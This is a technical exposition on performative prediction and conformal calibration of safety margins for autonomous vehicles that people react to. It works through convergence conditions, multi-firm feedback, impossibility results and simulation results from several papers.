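These examples show that the condition can't be relaxed in general, but a particular system may violate it and still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit model while applicants adjust 3 of their 10 recorded features to get better scores. The simulation used 18,357 real credit records, with invented applicant behavior. In one version, the bank took a single gradient step per round instead of refitting completely. The model converged when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly, even though none of the response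 strengths tested was low enough to meet the theorem's condition for that method. The condition can be stricter than a particular system needs because it combines worst-case values for sensitivity, smoothness and convexity, which rarely occur together.

Real firms also work with finite samples, and the corresponding theorem requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the previous limit. It guarantees only that the firm reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable predictor. The number of samples needed per round grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each case. Using a single error score per encounter keeps that number manageable, but using whole trajectories would require far more data than any fleet could collect.

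### When people remember earlier versions

The distribution map assumes that people react to the current controller as if it were the first they had met. The transition map of Brown and colleagues makes behaviour depend on past behaviour too. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that settling then requires a stable pair: a distribution of behaviour that no longer changes while the predictor stays in place, and a predictor that is the best choice for that distribution. A firm that recalibrates twice and gets the same margin may have the best predictor for current behaviour while that behaviour is still changing.

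Slow adjustment can also hide a runaway. Suppose the settled error is 0.4 + 1.1m, but people move only a fifth of the way to their settled behaviour each month, and the firm resets its margin monthly. A trial that compared two margins after one month would find a slope of 0.22, which looks very safe. But starting from people who are used to a car with no margin, the monthly errors follow the rule

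next error = 0.08 + 1.02 × current error

The margin grows by 9 centimetres in the first month and 11 in the twelfth, and it never stops growing. The convergence test has to use the slope after people have finished adjusting, even though the firm updates long before then.

If the slope is negative, slow adjustment helps. When the settled error is 2.1 − 1.1m, the same people move a fifth of the way each month, so the widening swings become a smooth approach to 1 metre. A firm that updated cautiously would have the same effect.

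The settled state may also depend on history. A fixed controller leads to the same limiting behaviour from every starting point only under certain conditions, which Brown and colleagues worked out. If those conditions fail, two cities with identical cars could settle differently because one of them first met a more aggressive version of the controller, and a slope from one city would be a poor guide to the other.

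### Several controllers learning at once

Pedestrians don't usually know which firm's software is driving the car in front of them. If they form one expectation about autonomous cars in general, each firm's errors depend on every firm's margin. Suppose each of several identical firms finds that its error is 0.4 metres plus 0.3 times the sum of all the margins. A firm that varies only its own margin measures a slope of 0.3, but when all the firms recalibrate together, the slope is 0.3 times the number of firms. One firm alone would settle at a margin of 0.57 metres, two at 1 metre and three at 4 metres. With four, the slope is 1.2 and the margins never settle.

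*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. Each learner has a ratio βε/γ, as in the single-learner theorem, but ε now measures how far that learner's data shift when all the learners' parameters change together. If the square root of the sum of the squared ratios is below 1, there is a unique stable equilibrium, and simultaneous retraining converges to it. With four firms in the example, each ratio is 0.6 (0.3 times the square root of 4), and the combined figure is 1.2, which matches the direct calculation.

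At such an equilibrium, each firm's predictor is the best one for the data it sees. A firm that understood its own effect on people might still do better by changing its predictor, so this isn't necessarily a Nash equilibrium. An earlier problem in practice is that no firm can measure the combined sensitivity by experimenting only on its own fleet. It would need its competitors to vary their margins too, or at least to disclose when they change them.

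Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied what happens beyond the safe range in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*. In their model, many learners predict the same outcome from the same features, and each prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction. Piliouras and Yu call the strength of this push the learner's influence. After each round, the learners shift some weight from one feature to another instead of refitting from scratch, and a learning rate determines how much they shift. Piliouras and Yu proved that for any fixed total influence, small enough learning rates bring the learners to the stable point, under mild technical conditions.

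They also proved that for any fixed learning rate, however small, the system becomes chaotic once the total influence passes a certain level. Chaotic here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but never stay together. The total influence can reach that level through one very powerful learner or many weak ones.

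Their simulation had two features and a stable weight of 0.7 on one of them. With a total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moved erratically for all 100 rounds. Their formula explains why. Near the stable point, each round multiplies any deviation by

1 − 20 × 0.05 × (1 + 14) × 0.7 × 0.3 = −2.15

The deviation changes sign and more than doubles. This is the same overshoot as in the margin rule with a slope of −1.1, but the weight must stay between 0 and 1, so it keeps moving around within that range instead of diverging. At the same influence, a learning rate below about 0.032 would bring the multiplier back above −1.

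In slides about the work, Piliouras and Yu apply this to traffic prediction, where an app's influence grows as more drivers follow it. A fleet of cars could also cross the threshold just by growing, with no change to its software. But the guarantee that cautious learners always converge depends on predictions pushing outcomes the opposite way. If predictions reinforce themselves strongly enough, as with the margin slope of 1.1, smaller steps only delay the failure. The model is also a simple linear one with a particular learning method, and Piliouras and Yu ask whether the threshold is general.

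### Guaranteeing coverage at equilibrium

Convergence alone doesn't give a safety engineer a coverage figure. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) looked for conditions that guarantee a chosen level of coverage, such as 90%, once a predictor is stable. Their measure of sensitivity, L, uses total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. If two predictors are a distance d apart, the distributions of behaviour they cause may differ by at most Ld in total variation. This measure suits the purpose because "the outcome falls inside the region" is an event, so its probability can't change by more than the total variation.

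If L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both coverage and a useful region for every environment with that sensitivity, however much data it collects. Here, a region is useful if it sometimes excludes at least one possible outcome.

The proof constructs two environments that look alike in every feasible experiment but have opposite equilibria. An example is a pair of towns where a pedestrian either crosses or doesn't, and a controller forecasts the chance of a crossing. In the bold town, the true chance is higher than the forecast by a small amount e, up to a maximum of 1 − e. In the timid town, it is lower than the forecast by e, down to a minimum of e. In both towns the true chance moves one for one with the forecast, so L is 1.

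Suppose a firm can make 1,000 observations, and let e be 0.0005. If the firm forecasts 50%, the true chance is 50.05% in the bold town and 49.95% in the timid one. A thousand observations estimate a rate near 50% only to within about 3 percentage points, so the firm can't tell the towns apart, and other forecasts aren't informative enough to help. Yet the only forecast that comes true is 99.95% in the bold town and 0.05% in the timid one, so at equilibrium nearly everyone crosses in the bold town and almost no one does in the timid one. A 90% region that excludes anything must therefore be "crosses" in the bold town and "doesn't cross" in the timid town. Since the firm doesn't know which town it is in, it must either risk choosing the wrong region or include both outcomes and prepare for everything. With more observations, the same argument works for a smaller e.

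When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but needs more data than usual. The argument again compares two towns, where the chance of a crossing is a + Lθ in one and a + δ + Lθ in the other, and θ is the forecast. Their equilibria are a/(1 − L) and (a + δ)/(1 − L), so a difference of δ at any fixed forecast becomes δ/(1 − L) at equilibrium. A difference of one percentage point grows to 2 points when L is 0.5 and to 10 points when L is 0.9. To keep the final error the same, the firm has to estimate the underlying behaviour 1/(1 − L) times more precisely. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so the data required grows as 1/(1 − L)². This is 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9.

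### From a nearly stable predictor to a coverage figure

No firm reaches equilibrium exactly. The transfer theorem of Mahrous and Di Pietro gives the price of stopping early. If the deployed predictor is within a distance ε of the stable one, and the firm then calibrates it on fresh data collected under that same predictor, coverage at equilibrium is at least

1 − α − Lε

Here ε is a distance between predictors, not the sensitivity in the earlier theorem. With a 90% target, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, the firm can claim 88% coverage. Ordinary split conformal prediction guarantees 90% for the behaviour around the deployed predictor, because the calibration data come from that behaviour. Moving to the stable predictor changes the distribution by at most Lε in total variation, so coverage can fall by at most that much. The 90% guarantee fails if the firm calibrates on its training data instead of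 a fresh sample.

The theorem separates the search for equilibrium from the calibration, so the search can use any method that gets close to a stable predictor. Mahrous and Di Pietro give two such methods. One retrains repeatedly, choosing from a finite list of candidate predictors, and calibrates the last one chosen. It makes few assumptions about the loss, but its data requirement grows as 1/(1 − L)³, so at L = 0.9 it needs 1,000 times the usual amount. It also needs many deployments. With 10,000 observations divided among the rounds of retraining, their formula gives 14 rounds at L = 0.5 and 88 at L = 0.9.

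The other method, for predictors with continuous parameters, discards the early rounds and averages the predictors from the later ones, which cancels much of the sampling noise. Its data requirement has the better exponent of 2, but it requires a smooth and strongly convex loss. It also replaces L with ρ = Lβ/γ, which must be below 1, a stricter condition whenever β is larger than γ. With L = 0.5 and β/γ = 1.6, ρ is 0.8 and the firm needs 25 times the usual data instead of 4 times. With the same L and β/γ = 3, ρ is 1.5 and the guarantee no longer holds.

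They tested the averaging method on the same public credit data that Perdomo and colleagues had used, with an invented rule for how applicants manipulate their records. As manipulation became stronger, intervals calibrated on the original, unmanipulated records fell well below 90% coverage. The averaging method stayed close to 90% by giving much wider intervals. This confirms that old calibration data are a poor basis for a new system, but the averaging method had a retrained predictor as well as fresh calibration data. A third arm, with the old predictor and fresh data, would have shown how much of the improvement comes from recalibrating alone.

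The synthetic experiments test the theory more directly. In one, outcomes followed a bell curve whose mean rose by L for each unit increase in the forecast, and Mahrous and Di Pietro looked for the smallest sample that kept the coverage shortfall below 2 percentage points. For L from 0 to 0.7, that sample size was close to 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which gives about 200 observations with no feedback, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The last two are 2.6 and 6.3 times the no-feedback size, less than the theory's factors of 4 and 11, because the constant 97 doesn't grow with the feedback. In another experiment, they placed the predictor at various distances from equilibrium. For small losses, coverage depended almost entirely on the product Lε, and it stayed above the theorem's lower bound.

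They also simulated the bold and timid towns. With 5,000 observations or more, the procedure failed every time, and in over 99.7% of runs it failed by including both outcomes. For a car this is the less dangerous failure, because it makes the car stand still rather than collide.

### What the threshold at 1 means for a real controller

The impossibility result applies to the whole class of environments with a given sensitivity, so a guarantee may still be possible in a particular environment with L above 1. The pedestrians in the earlier example, who dodge about only when the margin is under 1 metre, have no finite sensitivity because their behaviour jumps. A firm that knows this about them can still cover their errors with a 1-metre margin. Once L reaches 1, a firm can no longer rely on the sensitivity figure alone. It must also know something else about how people respond, such as the direction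 of the response or a limit on how far it can go.

The result also concerns only equilibrium. In the bold town, a firm that starts with a forecast of 50% and retrains on perfect data raises its forecast by 0.05 percentage points per round, so it would need about 1,000 rounds to reach the problematic equilibrium. If it stopped retraining and calibrated its current predictor, ordinary conformal prediction would work as long as people's behaviour didn't change, though with a forecast near 50%, a valid 90% region has to include both outcomes. Perdomo's later proof that calibrated probabilities are always achievable doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, as Mahrous and Di Pietro point out, because a forecast can match the observed frequencies perfectly without ruling out any outcome.

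A designer also has to check which sensitivity a number refers to. Suppose pedestrians' positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the centre moves by half a metre for each metre added to the margin. The earth mover's sensitivity is 0.5, and recalibration based on the average position would converge quickly. But a 10-centimetre change in the margin moves the curve by 5 centimetres, half its standard deviation, and the total variation between the old and new curves is about 0.2. That makes L about 2 per metre of margin, so the same pedestrians pass the earth mover's test but fail the total variation test. If the standard deviation were 1 metre, L would be only 0.2.

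The value of L depends on the units. An L of 2 per metre is the same sensitivity as an L of 0.02 per centimetre. The threshold at 1 has a clear meaning in the two-town example because the forecast and the outcome are both probabilities. For a margin in metres, ρ is safer to check because its units cancel if one computes β and γ on the same scale. L also depends on how one measures sensitivity. In the bell-curve experiment, L is the slope of the mean, and the total-variation sensitivity of the same model is only about 0.4 times as large. The data requirement in that experiment grew with the slope of the mean, which determines how quickly retraining converges there.

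The percentile slope from a margin trial is another quantity, which determines whether that percentile will settle when used as the next margin. It doesn't limit total variation, because behaviour can change a great deal while the 90th-percentile error stays the same. A firm therefore can't use a slope of 0.4 as L in the formula 1/(1 − L)² and order 2.8 times as much data.

The transfer theorem also assumes that people respond to the predictor but not to the region that the firm calibrates around it. A bank can widen its uncertainty interval without any applicant noticing, but a car that widens its safety margin drives differently, so people respond again after the final calibration step. The theorem covers a controller only if the firm counts the margin as part of what it deploys, so the firm can't leave calibrating the margin until last. Methods for updating margins inside a planner have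 to deal with this problem directly.

If the sensitivity is too high, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend limiting how strongly the predictor changes decisions. In their lending example, moving a bank's credit threshold changes the decision only for applicants between the old and new thresholds, so the sensitivity L is the effect of a loan on repayment multiplied by the density of applicants near the threshold. The same calculation applies to a car that brakes whenever the forecast chance of a person crossing exceeds a threshold. If braking raises the chance that a person crosses by 30 percentage points, and 2% of encounters fall within each percentage point near the threshold, L is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Slowing gradually over a range of forecasts, instead of braking at a single value, would spread the change over more encounters and make it smaller in each. Smaller software updates would not lower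 L, because they slow the firm's changes without weakening people's response to the final version.

The precision of the estimate matters more than its central value when L is close to the threshold. A firm that estimates L at 0.5 ± 0.05 needs between 3.3 and 4.9 times the usual data. If the estimate is 0.9 ± 0.05, the firm needs between 44 and 400 times the usual data, and a slightly wider interval would include 1, where no amount of data is enough.

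## Setting a safety margin that survives others' reactions

A firm that has found the feedback weak enough still has to choose a margin for its next deployment using only records from the current one. An at-convergence guarantee covers only the margin on which repeated recalibration settles. An episode is a period of driving with one fixed margin, and a per-episode guarantee also covers every margin the firm deploys before recalibration settles, so it protects people who meet the car while the margin is still changing.

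### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit aim for an at-convergence guarantee. Their procedure starts with a margin of zero and repeats these steps:

1. Deploy the car with the current margin.
2. Record a fixed number of encounters (250 per round in their simulations).
3. Calculate a new margin from the forecast errors by split conformal prediction.
4. Move most of the way from the current margin to the new one.
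5. Stop if the margin has almost stopped changing.

The car has a separate margin for each of the ten time steps in its forecast, because errors grow the further ahead it predicts. It replans at every step, so the margin for the next step is enough to prove that it keeps its distance, provided the planner always finds a plan. The margins for later steps help keep the car out of positions from which no safe plan exists.

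Step 4 is a smoothing filter. With a weight of 0.9 on the new value, a car whose current margin is 1 metre and whose newly calculated margin is 0.5 metres will use 0.55 metres. Smoothing limits how much the car's driving changes in one round, and therefore how much change the other agents have to react to.

The convergence condition uses two Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how much an output changes per unit of change in an input. L_MPC bounds how much everyone's movements shift, measured in earth mover's distance, when the margin changes. L_CP bounds how much the calculated margin changes when those movements shift. When L_MPC × L_CP is below 1, the margins approach a single fixed point, by the same argument as the convergence theorem for retraining.

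The safety guarantee holds only at that fixed point, where the old and new margins are the same. Until then, each new margin covers the prediction errors that occurred while people were reacting to the previous one.

### Simulations with two and three vehicles

Binny and Dixit tested the procedure on simulated vehicles that start on a circle and head for roughly opposite points, so their paths cross. They compared it with using no margin, with a margin calibrated once, and with a version of the procedure that retrains the forecaster in every round. The one-time method used all 1,000 calibration runs at once, while the repeated methods split the same number over four rounds.

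With two vehicles, only the ego vehicle kept a margin. The target was to miss the other vehicle's true position in at most 15% of forecasts, and the results come from 200 test runs:

| Two vehicles | Missed | Collisions | Reached goal without collision | Ego vehicle's deviation from its path | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0.12 | 6.10 s |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.63 | 7.64 s |
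| Recalibrated | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 0.32 | 6.67 s |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 0.29 | 6.83 s |

The one-time margin was much too wide. It prevented every collision, but the ego vehicle took long detours and sometimes got stuck facing the other vehicle until the 30-second limit ran out. Recalibration halved the detours and still met the target.

A guarantee that holds only at the end allows unsafe rounds before then, which a firm could accept in a simulator but not on a street. Without retraining, the miss rate went from 0.2% in the first round to 16.6% in the second, and then to 12.25% and 12.35%. The second margin missed the target, and 13 of its test runs (6.5%) ended in a collision, compared with none for the first margin. This looks like the overshoot that a negative slope produces. The wide first margin made the other vehicle easy to predict, so the next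 margin was too narrow.

With three vehicles, all of them kept margins, and the target was a miss rate of at most 10%:

| Three vehicles | Missed | Collisions | Reached goal without collision | Ego vehicle's deviation from its path | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 35.17% | 24.5% | 0.17 | 8.72 s |
| Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% | 0.65 | 11.04 s |
| Recalibrated | 11.03% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 1.04 | 13.29 s |
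| Recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.49 | 11.90 s |

This time the margin that was set only once was too narrow. So an engineer who knows that the calibration data are out of date still can't tell whether the resulting margin is wastefully wide or dangerously narrow.

Recalibration alone reached 11.03%, which is within sampling error of the 10% target for 200 runs. But its fixed point was unstable. When Binny and Dixit continued past the fourth round, where their stopping rule was met, the margins began to swing more and more widely. The swings were larger with less smoothing. A small change between rounds is therefore weak evidence of convergence, because a margin can pass close to a fixed point and then move away. A firm should run several more rounds in simulation before it trusts the result.

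The stopping rule matters too. In their text, Binny and Dixit compare successive smoothed margins, but their listed algorithm compares the newly calculated margin with the deployed one. The listed version is safer. With a smoothing weight of 0.2, the smoothed margin moves only a fifth of the way to the new value, so comparing smoothed margins with a tolerance of 0.2 would accept a margin that is a full unit too small.

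Retraining the forecaster gave the best results with three vehicles, and its margins appeared to settle. Its miss rates over the four rounds were 71.25%, 26.8%, 12.25% and 7.1%, so only the fourth margin met the target. A forecaster trained on current behaviour probably makes smaller errors, which would allow a narrower margin and disturb the other vehicles less. But these vehicles all ran similar planning software, so the simulations can't show whether retraining would stabilise the margins among people.

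### Covering every deployment

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start instead with a margin wide enough to be safe for any plan the car is allowed to follow. After each episode, they calculate how much they can narrow it without losing coverage in the next episode.

Let r be the current margin and q the percentile error that the firm measures while using it. The firm wants to deploy a new margin r′. This changes the car's plan, which changes the pedestrians' paths. Suppose that no pedestrian's position at any time shifts by more than κ metres for each metre of change in the margin. The constant κ is the product of two limits, one on how much the plan changes with the margin and one on how much pedestrians move when the plan changes. No forecast error can then grow by more than κ|r′ − r|, so the new margin is wide enough if

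r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

The extra term protects people from the firm's own update. The calculation works as if an adversary moved every pedestrian as far as κ allows, in whichever direction makes the forecast worst.

The new margin appears on both sides, so the firm has to solve for it. If the margin is shrinking, |r′ − r| equals r − r′. The smallest safe margin satisfies r′ = q + κ(r − r′), which rearranges to

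r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ), when q ≤ r

If the margin is growing, |r′ − r| equals r′ − r. The smallest safe margin satisfies r′ = q + κ(r′ − r), which gives

r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ), when q > r

If κ = 0.4, a car with a margin of 2 metres and a measured error of 1 metre gets a new margin of (1 + 0.8)/1.4 = 1.29 metres. Ordinary recalibration would cut the margin to 1 metre. The formula adds 0.29 metres to that because the margin is falling by 0.71 metres, and the error in predicting pedestrians could grow by 0.4 times that amount.

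Suppose the margin is 1 metre and the measured error is 1.2 metres. The new margin is (1.2 − 0.4)/0.6 = 1.33 metres. Raising it only to 1.2 metres would cover the measured error but not any further error caused by pedestrians responding to the increase. If κ were 1 or more, the firm could never be sure that widening the margin would make it cover the error, because each extra metre might add at least a metre of error.

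Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need a bound on how much the plan changes with the margin. It runs the planner for each candidate margin in turn, measures how much the resulting plan differs from the current one, and picks the smallest margin that passes. This takes more computation, but it uses the planner's actual behavior instead of a general bound.

### How much confidence each episode carries

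The measured error q has to be a little stricter than the ordinary percentile, so that the guarantee holds for the records in hand. For a tolerated failure rate α, n records and a chance δ of an unlucky sample, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrate for a failure rate of

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records, the formula gives a failure rate of 6.1%, so q is the 939th smallest error instead of roughly the 900th. With 200 records, q is the 198th smallest. With fewer than 150, the formula gives a negative failure rate, so there is no valid margin.

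The 95% confidence applies to each episode separately. Over 20 episodes, the guaranteed chance that all the margins are valid is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A firm that wants 95% confidence in the whole sequence can set δ to 0.0025 in each episode. With 1,000 records, it then uses the 955th smallest error, which usually adds little distance to the margin.

The proof also assumes that the car commits to a full sequence of controls at the start of an encounter and doesn't adjust it to what the pedestrian does. Most real cars replan many times a second. Binny and Dixit allow for replanning, but their guarantees are weaker.

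### A pedestrian and five drones

In the simulation with a pedestrian who veers away from the car, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs per episode. Both versions of their method narrowed the margin to about 0.78 units while keeping coverage at or above the 90% target throughout. The car's trips also became more efficient, as one would expect, since a narrower margin rules out fewer plans.

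The comparison method, naive recalibration, sets the new margin equal to the last measured error and adds nothing for how pedestrians respond to the update. Its coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only when the margin stopped changing. This is probably because pedestrians hardly react to a car that stays far away, so the first measured errors are small. With a margin based on those errors, the car then comes much closer and the pedestrians veer further than before.

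A drop to nearly zero is more extreme than a real street would produce, because all the simulated pedestrians react to the car by the same rule. The random part of their walk has a standard deviation of only about 0.11 units in each direction by the end of a run, so a margin that is a quarter of a unit too small is too small for almost all of them. Real pedestrians vary more, so a margin with the same error would be too small for only some of them.

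The simulation with five other drones used 200 recorded flights per episode and a κ of 0.6. The margin started at 8 metres. The first measured error was 1.31 metres, so the formula gave a new margin of (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update the margin had fallen to 1.02 metres. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the drone's score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

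No collisions occurred under any method, because these collision-averse drones barely reacted to the changes. The simulation therefore shows that the method can remove unnecessary distance, but it only weakly tests whether the extra protection matters.

In the drone study, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculated a percentile error for each of the five drones and used the largest. This covers each drone in at least 90% of flights, but in the worst case at least one of the five could leave its region in half of all flights. To cover all five together, a firm should find the largest error among the drones in each flight, then calculate the percentile of those largest errors.

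Naive recalibration ended with a wider margin than the robust method did. Both methods stop adjusting the margin only when it equals the measured error, and only one margin would meet that condition if the response never exceeded the assumed limit, κ = 0.6. Unless the difference is due to sampling error, either naive recalibration had not finished settling or the response was sometimes stronger than 0.6.

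### Convergence when κ is above one third

Coverage in each episode doesn't depend on the margin settling, but a firm would like to know whether it will. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove convergence only for κ below 1/3, but they used 0.6 for the drones.

Let T(r) be the true percentile error around a car with margin r, and let m be the fixed point, where T(m) = m. By the definition of κ, T(r) is never further from m than κ times the distance between r and m. Leaving out sampling error, the formula for a growing margin gives

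(1 − κ)(r′ − m) = (T(r) − m) − κ(r − m)

Each term on the right can be as large as κ times the current distance from m. If both act in the same direction, the new distance can be up to 2κ/(1 − κ) times the old one. This factor is below 1 only when κ is below 1/3, and it is 3 at κ = 0.6. The proof applies this factor to every episode, including those in which the margin shrinks.

A sharper result follows from the same formulas, although Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues don't state it. Suppose the margin starts above m, as their method intends. T(r) is then at most m + κ(r − m), which is less than r, so the margin shrinks. The formula for shrinking gives

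(1 + κ)(r′ − m) = (T(r) − m) + κ(r − m)

The first term on the right is at least −κ(r − m), so the sum can't be negative and the new margin can't fall below m. The sum is also at most 2κ(r − m). Each update therefore reduces the excess over m to at most 2κ/(1 + κ) times its previous size, and this factor is below 1 whenever κ is below 1. At κ = 0.6 it is 0.75, so each update removes at least a quarter of the excess.

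A margin that starts below m also recovers. The term −κ(r − m) in the formula for a growing margin is then positive and at least as large as any shortfall in T(r), so one update raises the margin to m or above, and it descends from there.

With real data, sampling error can push the margin below m, and the next update may overshoot. If every measured error is within C of the true value, the same algebra shows that the margin ends up at most C/(1 − κ) below m and at most (1 + κ)C/(1 − κ)² above it. With κ = 0.6 and C = 5 centimetres, the margin ends up at most 12.5 centimetres below m and 50 centimetres above it, so most of the possible error is on the cautious side.

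### When a pedestrian either goes or waits

All of this depends on small changes in the margin causing small changes in behaviour. But a pedestrian at the kerb often makes an all-or-nothing choice. For example, they might cross if they have at least 4 seconds before the car arrives and otherwise wait. If a slightly wider margin makes the car slow down earlier, and the time available rises from 3.99 to 4.01 seconds, the pedestrian crosses instead of waiting. After walking for 5 seconds at 1.4 metres per second, they are 7 metres from where they would have been. If the margin changed by 1 centimetre, κ is at least 700.

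The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues needs a κ that holds for every pedestrian, so the proof fails if even a few people behave like this. Binny and Dixit's condition is easier to meet because it concerns the population as a whole, and people switch at different points. Suppose 1% of pedestrians change from waiting to crossing for every 10 centimetres added to the margin. The average position then moves by 7 centimetres for each 10 centimetres added, so L_MPC is only 0.7.

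L_CP has the same problem. Binny and Dixit argue that it is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That is true when every error changes by a similar small amount, but a percentile can jump when a few errors change by a lot. Suppose 9.5% of pedestrians cross unexpectedly, with errors of 7 metres, and everyone else's error is below half a metre. The 90th-percentile error is then below half a metre. If another 1% start to cross unexpectedly, it jumps to 7 metres, even though errors shift by only 7 centimetres on average.

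Planners can also jump between routes, and Binny and Dixit note that their assumption needs constraints that don't switch abruptly. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive their limit on the planner for convex problems, in which any blend of two allowed plans is also allowed. Avoiding a person is not a convex problem, because a path halfway between passing on the left and passing on the right goes through the person.

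A firm can allow for abrupt choices by treating them separately from gradual ones. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets robust margins for outside changes such as heavier traffic, and leaves changes caused by the ego agent to future work. One measure of shift it discusses suits this problem because it distinguishes small changes that affect everyone from arbitrary changes that affect a few. Suppose an update makes at most 2% of pedestrians change their decision and adds at most 0.1 metres to everyone else's error. The pre-update 92nd-percentile error plus 0.1 metres then still covers 90% of pedestrians.

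In the example where 9.5% of pedestrians cross unexpectedly, the 92nd-percentile error is already 7 metres, so no moderate margin around a single forecast will work. The car needs a forecaster that predicts both crossing and waiting, and a plan that is safe in either case.

### Lowering a threshold without exceeding the risk limit

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits how much the risk changes, rather than how far anyone moves. Its method applies to any system with one adjustable threshold, where a higher setting is more cautious and the highest has no loss. A safety margin qualifies if the loss is 1 when the forecast error exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise, which makes the average loss the miss rate.

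The firm starts at the safest threshold and collects records. For each lower threshold, it adds up three amounts:

- the loss that those records would have produced at the lower threshold
- an allowance c for sampling error
- an allowance for people's response, equal to a constant τ times the reduction in the threshold

The method deploys the lowest threshold that keeps the total within the risk limit, collects new records and repeats. For example, suppose 3% of the errors recorded with a 2-metre margin exceed 1.5 metres, c is 2 percentage points and τ is 10 points per metre. Cutting the margin to 1.5 metres then gives a total of 3 + 2 + (10 × 0.5) = 10%, which just meets a 10% limit.

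The constant τ must be at least as large as the true sensitivity of the loss. This requirement works much better for a pedestrian who either goes or waits. If 1% of people change their decision for every 10 centimetres of margin, they can raise the miss rate by at most 10 percentage points per metre, however far each of them walks. Gradual changes in other people's errors would add to this figure. The proof also requires a loss that changes continuously with the threshold, but a simple hit-or-miss loss jumps, so Li and colleagues replace the jump with a very steep slope in their experiment.

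The procedure stops when an update would lower the threshold by less than a minimum step. If the firm wants the final risk to be within Δα of the limit, that step is

(Δα − 2c) / 2τ

With Δα = 6 points and the same c and τ as before, the step is 10 centimetres, so the procedure can take at most 20 rounds from a starting margin of 2 metres. Doubling τ halves the step and doubles the maximum number of rounds. If Δα is no larger than 2c, the procedure can't start and the car keeps its safest setting.

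Because the number of rounds is limited, Li and colleagues can divide the chance of error among the rounds in advance. They prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, every deployment stays within the risk limit and the last deployment's risk is also within Δα of that limit. For 90% confidence over 20 rounds with c at 2 points, the simplest bound they list requires about 7,500 encounters per round. A normal approximation reduces this to about 1,800.

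Li and colleagues tested the method on real credit records with simulated manipulation. A bank automatically approved applicants whose predicted risk was low enough, and a loss occurred when an approved applicant later fell seriously behind on payments. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if this was enough to get them approved. The limit on the average loss was 0.3, Δα was 0.082, and each round used 2,000 records. They calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38.

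With τ at 2, almost all of the 1,000 repetitions ended between 0.218 and 0.3, as the theorem guarantees. The same was true with τ at 1, which is below the calculated sensitivity. The failure rate exceeded the permitted 10% only when τ was lowered to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. The calculated sensitivity was therefore probably much larger than the real one, so the bank took smaller steps and more rounds than it needed to.

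A second experiment limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, which matters when most cases are harmless and a few are severe. The same formulas apply, but τ has to be ten times the sensitivity, because a change in behaviour could fall entirely within that worst tenth. The experiment needed 10,000 records per round, and the target was only to finish within 0.12 of a limit of 0.25. A firm that cares about rare, serious errors should expect a similar increase in the number of records it needs.

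A firm applying the method to cars can calculate the miss rate at a narrower margin than it has ever deployed, because old records show which errors would have exceeded that margin. It can't do the same for collisions, because the records don't show whether a less cautious car would have hit someone. The procedure also never raises the threshold, so if pedestrians later become harder to predict, the firm needs a separate rule for widening the margin, such as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' formula for growing margins.

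Neither method accounts for people who are still adapting to an earlier update. Both base their allowance on the size of the next change, so a firm that keeps its margin unchanged adds no allowance, even if pedestrians are becoming less predictable every month. The firm should wait for behaviour to settle before it calibrates, or add an allowance for the change still to come. If errors are growing by 5 centimetres a month and the next update is three months away, that allowance is 15 centimetres.

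## Judging whether the settled state is safe

When recalibration stops changing the margin, the controller is matched to the behaviour around it, but that behaviour may still be dangerous. Forecast accuracy, coverage, the collision rate and the harm to everyone on the street, which engineers tend to treat as interchangeable, need not change together once people adapt, and some can improve while others get worse.

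A crossing is a conflict if the car and the pedestrian will collide unless the car prevents it. In an invented example, 2% of 10,000 crossings are conflicts and the car fails to prevent a collision in 1% of those conflicts, so there are 200 conflicts and 2 collisions. The firm then ships a controller that fails in only 0.5% of conflicts. Pedestrians learn that it brakes reliably and step out more often, until 6% of crossings are conflicts. There are now 600 conflicts and 3 collisions in every 10,000 crossings.

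The new controller fails half as often in any given conflict, yet collisions have risen by half. Its forecasts may also be more accurate and have higher coverage, because people who nearly always step out are easy to predict. Halving the failure rate reduces collisions only if conflicts less than double. If conflicts had risen to 3% of crossings, there would have been 1.5 collisions per 10,000 crossings, a quarter fewer than before, rather than the half fewer expected if conflicts had not risen.

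Collisions are so rare that a firm would need about 390,000 crossings with each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per 10,000, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the rise in conflicts from 2% to 6% would take fewer than 400. The collision count is itself only a proxy for harm, since three bumps at walking pace may injure people less than two crashes at 50 km/h.

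### How far a stable predictor can be from the best one

There is a theorem that seems to offer reassurance. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every performatively stable predictor lies within a fixed distance of every performatively optimal one:

distance ≤ 2L_zε/γ

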